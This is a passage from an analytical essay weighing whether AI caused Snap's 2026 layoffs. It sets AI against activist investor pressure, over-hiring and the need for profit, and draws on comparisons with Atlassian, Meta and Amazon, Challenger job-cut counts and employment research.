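Atlassian, an Australian company that makes software for organizing teamwork, cut 1,600 jobs. Its chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, wrote in a memo that this was mainly to "self-fund further investment in AI and enterprise sales" (Atlassian, 2026). He also said it would be "disingenuous" to pretend that AI did not change the number of roles Atlassian needed in certain areas, UC Today reported, but he did not say how many of the cuts were due to that change.

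Cannon-Brookes had earlier predicted that Atlassian would employ more engineers in five years, according to The Next Web's *Atlassian is cutting 1,600 jobs and replacing its CTO* (2026). The prediction could still come true, since it concerned only engineers and the five years are not over. Atlassian's shares had lost more than half their value since January because investors feared that AI agents would make ordinary business software obsolete. AI can therefore lead to layoffs by threatening what a company sells, even if it does none of the employees' work. Snap closed its augmented-reality business for retailers in 2023 partly because of such a threat.

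Atlassian expected its layoffs to cost $225 million to $236 million (CRN's *Atlassian Plans 1,600 Layoffs With Savings Shift To AI, Enterprise Sales*), or more than $140,000 per person, and to be largely complete by the end of June.

Meta's personnel chief, Janelle Gale, wrote in a memo that laying off 10% of staff would help the company run more efficiently and "offset the other investments we're making" (TheWrap's *Meta to Cut 10% of Staff as Company Centers AI Initiatives* (2026)). Meta confirmed that the memo was genuine (Ruwitch's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026)). The company also closed 6,000 open roles.

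Gale did not name AI in that sentence, but Meta's other investments were mostly in AI. The Next Web's *Meta is cutting 8,000 jobs to pay for AI* (2026) put Meta's spending on AI infrastructure for the year at $115 billion to $135 billion. Even if each of the 8,000 jobs had cost Meta $500,000 a year, the layoffs would save $4 billion a year, or about 3% of that spending. However, companies spread the cost of data centers over several years in their accounts. If Meta spread its spending over five years, its annual profit would fall by $23 billion to $27 billion, and the layoffs would offset about a sixth of that.

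Meta also seems to have expected AI to do more of the work. It was reorganizing employees into small "pods" built around AI, much like Snap's squads, and recording keystrokes to train AI agents. Most of the cuts were in engineering and product teams, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta First Asked Employees to Work From Home*. The Next Web reported that Meta planned more layoffs for the second half of the year.

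### Forecasts at Amazon and Procter & Gamble

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees in June 2025 that he expected AI to shrink the corporate workforce over the next few years. But when Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs that October, he said the reason was the company's culture, meaning too many layers of management, and not AI, at least for the moment. Amazon cut another 16,000 jobs in January 2026 and again spoke of removing layers. Jassy's forecast and his explanation could both be true, though a manager who expects to need fewer people soon has less reason to keep them now.

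Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, announced the longest-range plan. In November 2026 it said it would reduce the staff who make and deliver its products by 20% to 30% by 2030, and it named AI among the reasons. Nobody can check this claim yet, but employees and investors can compare the target with what the technology turns out to do.

### Counting the layoffs that companies blame on AI

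The most widely quoted count of job cuts attributed to AI comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers hire to help laid-off staff find new work. Every month it adds up the job cuts US employers announce and sorts them by the reason the employer gave, with AI as a separate category since 2023. In the first 11 months of 2026, employers cited AI in 142,393 cuts, or 21% of the total, compared with 54,694 in the same months of 2025, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). If Challenger put all of Snap's roughly 1,000 layoffs in the AI category, they make up about 0.7% of its 2026 count.

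Job cuts for all reasons fell by 41% over the same period, to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, 2026, in *Challenger Report*). Government accounted for most of the drop, because it had announced very large cuts in early 2025. AI's share of all cuts therefore grew partly because the total fell.

The share also varied widely during the year. The table combines the November totals with those in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' May *Challenger Report* (2026) and Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), which covers the months to July.

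| 2026 | All announced cuts | Cuts citing AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to May | 397,755 | 87,714 | 22% |
| June and July | 79,278 | 24,999 | 32% |
| August to October | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| Total | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

In May alone the share was 40%. The swings must come from which companies were cutting and how they explained it, since AI did not get worse at office work between May and October. A few large employers can determine a month's figure. In November, consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts and insurers announced 5,711. Procter & Gamble and the insurer Allstate both cited AI. Employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, announced 15,790 cuts, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Procter & Gamble's plan for the next four years appears to account for most of the month's AI total.

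CME Group, which runs financial exchanges, advises caution in reading Challenger's count of announced job cuts because it does not separate layoffs planned for the near future from later ones. Some announced cuts never happen. Challenger also seems to list each cut under only one reason, since the publication Human Resources Director adds the cuts blamed on AI to those blamed on the economy as if none overlap. If so, a layoff with three reasons would appear under only one of them. Challenger has a single category for AI, which could include both cuts made because AI does the work, as Block claimed, and cuts made to offset investments, as at Meta.

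### No one ticks New York's box

About a year after New York added a checkbox for automation to its layoff notices, no employer had checked it. Nationwide, employers cited AI for 54,836 of the job cuts they announced in 2025.

An executive who credits AI in a letter to shareholders may see the share price jump, as Dorsey did, but ticking a box on a state form brings no such reward and invites further questions. Many companies could also leave the box empty in good faith. A company that cuts jobs to pay for data centers has not automated those jobs, and neither has one that expects AI to take over the work next year. Only claims as strong as Block's are hard to reconcile with the fact that no company ticked the box.

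### AI washing

Critics call it AI washing when a company attributes job cuts to AI that it made for other reasons. Bloomberg's *Dorsey's 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) described a deep cynicism about companies that present old-fashioned cost-cutting as forward-looking. Citing AI makes a company sound modern and well run, whereas admitting to over-hiring or weak sales reflects badly on its managers.

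Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in February 2026 that some companies were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. He said AI was also displacing some workers, and that he did not know the exact percentage. Altman is not neutral, because OpenAI sells AI tools. The company would rather not be blamed for unemployment, but it also gains when employers believe its products can do their employees' work.

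Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor market research firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that claims of AI replacing workers on a large scale do not match the labor data. A February 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, based on a survey of about 6,000 executives, also found that AI had made little difference at their companies so far. Both arguments concern the average employer, and Block and Snap say they are ahead of the average. Both companies also write software, the work at which AI agents have improved fastest.

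Companies can also understate AI's part in their layoffs. When Block announced its cut, Stephen Innes of SPI Asset Management said that some other large employers had played down the link to AI. A company may want to avoid frightening its remaining staff or fighting with politicians and unions. Block itself is an example, since it emphatically credited AI in February but wrote only of "better tools" in November. Anyone who sorts layoffs by stated reason would probably count the November round as restructuring.

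The count also excludes jobs that disappear without a layoff. Meta closed 6,000 open roles and Snap closed more than 300, and a company that stops replacing people who leave may never announce it. If AI mainly reduces hiring, a count of layoffs will miss most of its effect, even when employers are honest about their reasons.

### What employment research finds

Economists have compared occupations to avoid relying on the reasons companies give for job cuts. They rate each occupation by its exposure to AI, meaning how many of its tasks AI could do or help with, and check whether employment has changed differently in the most exposed occupations.

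In August, Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reported in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They did not find that AI was putting large numbers of people out of work overall. One possible reason for the gap is that beginners do more of the routine tasks that AI handles well, while experienced staff decide what to build and check the results.

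In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026), France's central bank, the Banque de France, found a weaker pattern. Permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but the total number of employees had not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a cause affecting young people generally, such as a weak economy.

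These studies can't settle whether AI caused the cuts at one company, because they estimate averages, and large effects at a few companies may not show up in an average. Suppose that 5 out of 100 companies of equal size each cut 16% of their staff because of AI, while the other 95 each grow by 1%. Total employment then rises by 0.15%, so a researcher who looks only at the total finds no job losses. And even if AI has reduced employment among young programmers across the country, a particular employer may have laid off its programmers because it was losing money.

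Researchers can compare occupations that are more exposed to AI with those that are less exposed, but no company with the same losses and the same activist investor, and without AI, exists to compare with Snap. Snap has also not published the ages or occupations of the people it laid off, so outsiders can't check whether its cuts fit the pattern that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found.

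## Whether AI was the reason for Snap's cuts

There is no comparable company to measure Snap against, so the best evidence of its motives is what it wrote and did. AI has a smaller role in Snap's documents than in many headlines about them.

### What Snap wrote

In his memo, Spiegel told employees that the savings would bring Snap closer to a net profit. He then wrote that the changes "are necessary to realize Snap's long-term potential" and, in the same sentence, that advances in AI "enable our teams to reduce repetitive work". He presented AI as a reason to think that the remaining employees would manage. He stated the need for the changes as a fact but introduced the claim about AI with "we believe".

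A company of any size would welcome less repetitive work, more speed and better support for users. Spiegel did not write that Snap needed fewer people because of AI. The closest he came was praising what small squads had done with AI tools.

Snap's formal reason for the layoffs in the 8-K is "increased operational efficiencies", which could include AI but could just as well mean fewer layers of management. Elsewhere in the filing, Snap called the layoffs a "strategic reprioritization", a change in what it works on. It mentioned "our AI transformation" only in the standard list of expectations that might turn out to be wrong. The closest link to AI is in the Investor Update, where one slide puts "AI-Driven Transformation" beside the job cuts and the savings, though the presentation's title is about the path to a net profit.

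Three weeks later, Snap explained the layoffs to investors without mentioning AI. In its first-quarter letter, Snap wrote that investors increasingly cared about how soon its progress would turn into earnings, then immediately discussed the "difficult but necessary action" it had taken in April. On the May earnings call, Ross Sandler of Barclays asked Spiegel about Irenic's 70-page presentation. Spiegel, also without mentioning AI, replied that Snap had "taken some strong actions already" to improve discipline and profitability, according to Snap's transcript.

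### What the headlines made of it

Many journalists took AI, a supporting point in Spiegel's memo, and made it the main one. TechRepublic's *Tech Layoffs Continue* (2026) reported that Snap was "blaming AI for making a smaller team just as capable". The Next Web's *Snap cuts 1,000 jobs as Spiegel bets AI can do the work* (2026) made a similar claim in its headline, although the article called the cuts "all but inevitable" because of Snap's finances. Snap itself had told investors that AI let small teams do the work of much larger ones, but someone who read only the headlines would think that Spiegel's memo also put AI first.

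Other outlets used the same documents but gave AI less prominence. The Associated Press story in Fortune quoted the filing and did not mention AI. BNN Bloomberg (2026) put activist pressure ahead of AI in the headline of a Reuters report, and Entrepreneur's *Snap Is Cutting 1,000 Jobs After an Activist Investor Said It ‘Over-Hired’* left AI out. Five days later, Fortune (2026) wrote that Snap had cited AI as "part of its rationale", which is probably the closest of these accounts to the memo.

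### Did AI reduce the work?

If AI had reduced the labor Snap needed, Snap should have hired less as its AI improved and cut most deeply where AI saved the most work.

Snap's hiring record does not fit well with AI being the reason for the cuts. Full-time headcount rose from 5,206 in mid-2025 to 5,381 in March 2026, while AI's share of Snap's code grew from about a quarter to about two-thirds over much the same period. Snap still had more than 300 open roles when it announced the layoffs.

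Snap has not published how many people each team lost, so the evidence on teams is incomplete. Most of the figures for gains from AI come from the prepared remarks for the August earnings call, in which Snap (2026) reported its largest improvements.

| Work | Gain Snap credits to AI | What is known about the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Code commits (saved sets of edits) per engineer up 75% in a year | Most of the 95 jobs on the Washington list |
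| User support | Support tickets down about 62% since January | No figures |
| Checking images in ads | Automated share of first checks up from 40% to nearly 90% in a year | No figures |
| Product and partnerships | None reported | Hit hardest, according to The Next Web |
| Recruiting | None reported | Some jobs on the Washington list |

Snap had a simpler reason to need fewer people in partnerships, since it was paying content and developer partners about a quarter less than a year earlier.

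Engineering is the best test of whether AI drove the cuts, because it is the largest group and Snap reports large gains from AI there. Research and development accounted for about 48% of the restructuring charges, excluding lease-termination costs and assuming Snap booked those costs under administration. That is close to engineers' share of the staff, so the cut looks roughly even across departments, as it would if managers had told every department to save money.

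An even cut doesn't rule out AI as a reason. A company with a long list of unfinished projects may want to keep engineers who have become more productive and save money elsewhere. Snap seems to have wanted more software rather than the same amount from fewer people. If the labor it needed were proportional to commits, a 75% gain in commits would have let it match the previous year's output with 57% of its engineers, and it kept far more than that.

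Layoffs can also raise commits per engineer by removing people who write little code. But even if the 16% who left had made no commits, the average would have risen by only 19%. Most of the 75% increase must come from something else, and AI is the obvious candidate.

AI saved labor most clearly in checking ads. If nearly 90% of first checks are automatic, people do about 10% of them instead of 60%, or one-sixth as many for the same number of ads. Snap said the automation lowered its operating costs but did not say whether employees or contractors had done the work. If contractors had, AI's most direct effect on jobs would mostly have been on people outside the 16% of full-time staff that Snap cut.

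### Irenic's fifteen days

Snap announced about 1,000 job cuts 15 days after Irenic called for 1,000. The timing and size are consistent with Irenic's campaign having caused the cuts. If it did, Snap should also not have been preparing them long before the campaign.

Snap announced its 2022 and 2024 layoffs as a percentage of staff. This time it also gave a total, which reached 1,000 only because it included about 150 people outside the full-time headcount, probably contractors. Including them would fit a wish to be seen meeting Irenic's number, but it would also fit a wish simply to say how many people were affected. Because 1,000 is a round number, Snap and Irenic could easily have arrived at it separately.

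Snap's statement that its review took several months is the main evidence that Irenic did not cause the cuts. By 15 April Snap had chosen the people, estimated the severance costs, revised its forecasts and scheduled departures in Washington through June. That is a lot to do in the 15 days after Irenic's letter, although Dorsey said that Block took three weeks to go from idea to execution on a cut four times as large. Irenic may also have spoken to Snap before publishing the letter, as activists often do.

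But Spiegel wrote that Snap had spent those months reviewing its work, without saying that it was planning layoffs of this size. Snap added 120 employees in the first quarter, which would be odd if it had already decided to lay off about 850. It is plausible that a review was under way and that Irenic's letter led Snap to decide on layoffs sooner or to make them larger.

Irenic could not outvote the founders, so it could not force the decision. Entrepreneur wrote that when an activist with a 2.5% stake "tells you to fire people, you listen," but that can't be the whole explanation, because Spiegel did not follow most of Irenic's other demands, including the one about Specs.

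### Had Snap hired too many people?

If this explanation is right, Snap should have been able to cut staff without losing much, even without AI. In mid-2024, before AI agents could do much of an engineer's work, Snap operated with about as many people as it had in June 2026. It therefore didn't necessarily need AI to run with a workforce of that size, although by June 2026 it had more users, more subscribers and a pair of glasses to launch.

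Snap has also tended to hire after layoffs. The Next Web reported that its workforce peaked at about 6,100 in 2022. The earlier cuts of 20%, 3% and 10%, applied one after another, would have reduced that to about 4,260, but Snap had over 1,000 more employees than that in March 2026.

Whether Snap hired too many people depends on what the new employees produced. Headcount grew by 7% in 2025, more slowly than revenue, which grew by 11%. Snap did not say in April that it had over-hired. Admitting it would have been awkward for Spiegel, who had hoped in 2022 that one deep cut would make another unlikely.

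It is hard to tell from Snap's results whether AI made the cuts possible or the company had simply hired too many people. In either case, Snap would be expected to keep working well afterwards, so Spiegel's report of fewer reliability problems in August fits both explanations.

### The need for profit

Snap cut jobs in earlier periods of slow growth, and its explanation for the 2026 layoffs is mainly about its financial target, as we would expect if it mainly needed profit. Snap did not cite AI for its deeper cut in 2022, which *Snap is cutting 20% of its workforce while slashing investments* (Barinka, 2022) described as an attempt to rein in costs after growth in ad revenue slowed.

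Savings the size of the 2026 target would have turned Snap's 2025 net loss of $460 million into a small profit if everything else had stayed the same. Advertising was still weak. Snap reported that it showed about 17% more ads in the first quarter but earned about 12% less for each, so ad revenue rose 3%.

Snap was also losing the $400 million that Perplexity was to pay it. Snap said in February that the two companies had not agreed on a path to a broader rollout, according to a Reuters report by Singh. The relationship ended before the end of the first quarter, so Snap knew about the loss when it decided on the layoffs. In the headline of Bloomberg's report, Levine (2026) gave the search for profitability as the reason for the layoffs.

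This explanation fits the documents best, but it does not explain why the cuts came in April. Snap had needed profit for years, and it was in no emergency that month. It had about $2.8 billion in cash and securities, and its first-quarter adjusted EBITDA of about $233 million was well above the $186.8 million that analysts expected. Something else determined the timing, and Irenic's campaign was the most visible change.

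### Money for Specs and computing

Snap said in its filing that it wanted to move resources to its "highest-priority initiatives". If that was the aim, the savings would go to other projects and total spending should not fall much. Snap's adjusted operating expenses did keep growing after the layoffs.

Snap probably did not plan to spend the savings on computing for AI, because it left its forecast for infrastructure costs unchanged on the day it announced the layoffs and later raised it only slightly. Meta's explanation for its own layoffs, that they offset investments mostly in AI, does not apply to Snap.

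Specs, Snap's glasses, are a better candidate. In its May letter, Snap named a more profitable core business and disciplined investment in the glasses as two parts of a single priority. Spiegel said in August that stronger free cash flow would let Snap invest in Specs while also offsetting dilution and strengthening its balance sheet, according to Snap's transcript (2026). Without figures for Specs, though, nobody outside Snap can trace the money.

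Specs may matter more as the saving that Spiegel chose not to make. Irenic Capital Management's *Irenic Sends Letter to Snap Inc. Co-Founder and CEO Evan Spiegel* (2026) put the cash cost of the glasses at about $500 million a year, almost exactly what Snap hoped to save by its restructuring. If the estimate is right, Snap could have saved a similar amount by closing Specs, though that would have eliminated jobs too, but different ones. By laying off people across the company instead, Spiegel could offer investors lower costs and keep the project he cared about most.

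### Sceptics, and the case for Spiegel

Alan Cohen, a data analyst at the currency company RationalFX, thought AI was probably somewhere between a real substitute for workers and a convenient excuse, but he leaned towards the excuse. He told LeadDev that when the financial need comes before the capability, AI looks "more like cover than cause" (*Snap slashes 1,000 jobs in AI-driven efficiency push*, 2026). The order of events is weaker evidence than Cohen suggests, because Snap has needed money for as long as it has been a public company. The need would have come before any new technology, however useful.

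The same article quotes Michael O'Grady of the research firm Forrester, who forecasts that up to 2030 AI will mostly help people in the jobs it affects instead of displacing them. The forecast is a reason to doubt any single company's claim that AI was behind its cuts, but it covers the whole labor market and includes no information about Snap.

Some analysts cared less about the motive than about whether the cuts would work. Russ Mould, investment director at the British investment platform AJ Bell, told Singh that cutting costs "may appease an activist in the near term", but he thought it was unclear whether this would leave Snap with a defensible business. Benzinga reported that an analyst named Jones raised Snap's profit forecasts by more than its sales forecasts but stayed cautious about the shares.

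There is a good case for taking Spiegel at his word. He was making strong claims for AI well before Irenic appeared. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bernard L. Schwartz Lecture With Evan Spiegel of Snap Inc*, he said that AI was already outperforming people at Snap on repetitive tasks that require very good judgment. He gave the talk in the second half of 2025, judging by the 930 million monthly users he mentioned. Coding tools then improved quickly over the winter, when Snap says it was reviewing its work. This would explain why he asked a team of 5,000 for more effort in September, then called for a smaller team in April.

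He also had reasons not to blame AI. In the same lecture he said that most Americans were worried about losing their jobs to it, and his pessimistic scenario was that companies would apply it to large numbers of well-paid jobs faster than people expected. Given those views and Snap's mostly young customers, connecting AI to layoffs carried some risk for him.

His example in the lecture, content moderation, is less helpful to his case. He said it would be almost impossible for people to do for 930 million users. In that case AI does work that Snap could never have hired enough people to do, so it doesn't save the company any wages.

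### How the causes fit together

None of the five explanations excludes the others. A manager deciding how many people to lay off weighs the savings against the work that will go undone. Losses and impatient investors make the savings matter more, while AI reduces the amount of work left undone. Either factor can make a small layoff larger, and a manager under financial pressure has more incentive to believe that the AI is good enough.

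AI probably did not cause the cuts, because Snap would likely have made them without it. Snap had already laid off 20% and then 10% of its staff without AI to take over their work, and in April 2026 it had a large annual loss, slow ad growth, a lost contract and public pressure from an activist investor.

AI also probably would not have been enough to cause the cuts without the financial pressure. Snap's use of AI and its headcount both grew from mid-2025 to March 2026. The tools were weaker for most of that time, though, so AI might eventually have led to cuts on its own.

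The claim that AI made deeper cuts possible is easier to believe and closer to what Spiegel wrote. If AI saved Snap's engineers 10% of their working time, a figure assumed here for illustration, Snap could do the same engineering with 10% fewer of them. If it cut 16%, it could make up the other six percentage points only if some engineers had not been fully occupied, those who stayed worked longer hours, or Snap gave up some work. Spiegel's mention of "tough choices" about where to invest suggests that it did give up some work.

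The size of the cut can't confirm that AI was the reason, because 16% is between the sizes of Snap's two earlier large cuts, which were made without AI. Snap could show how much difference AI made by publishing, for each team, the number of jobs it cut, the work AI took over, and the work that stopped.
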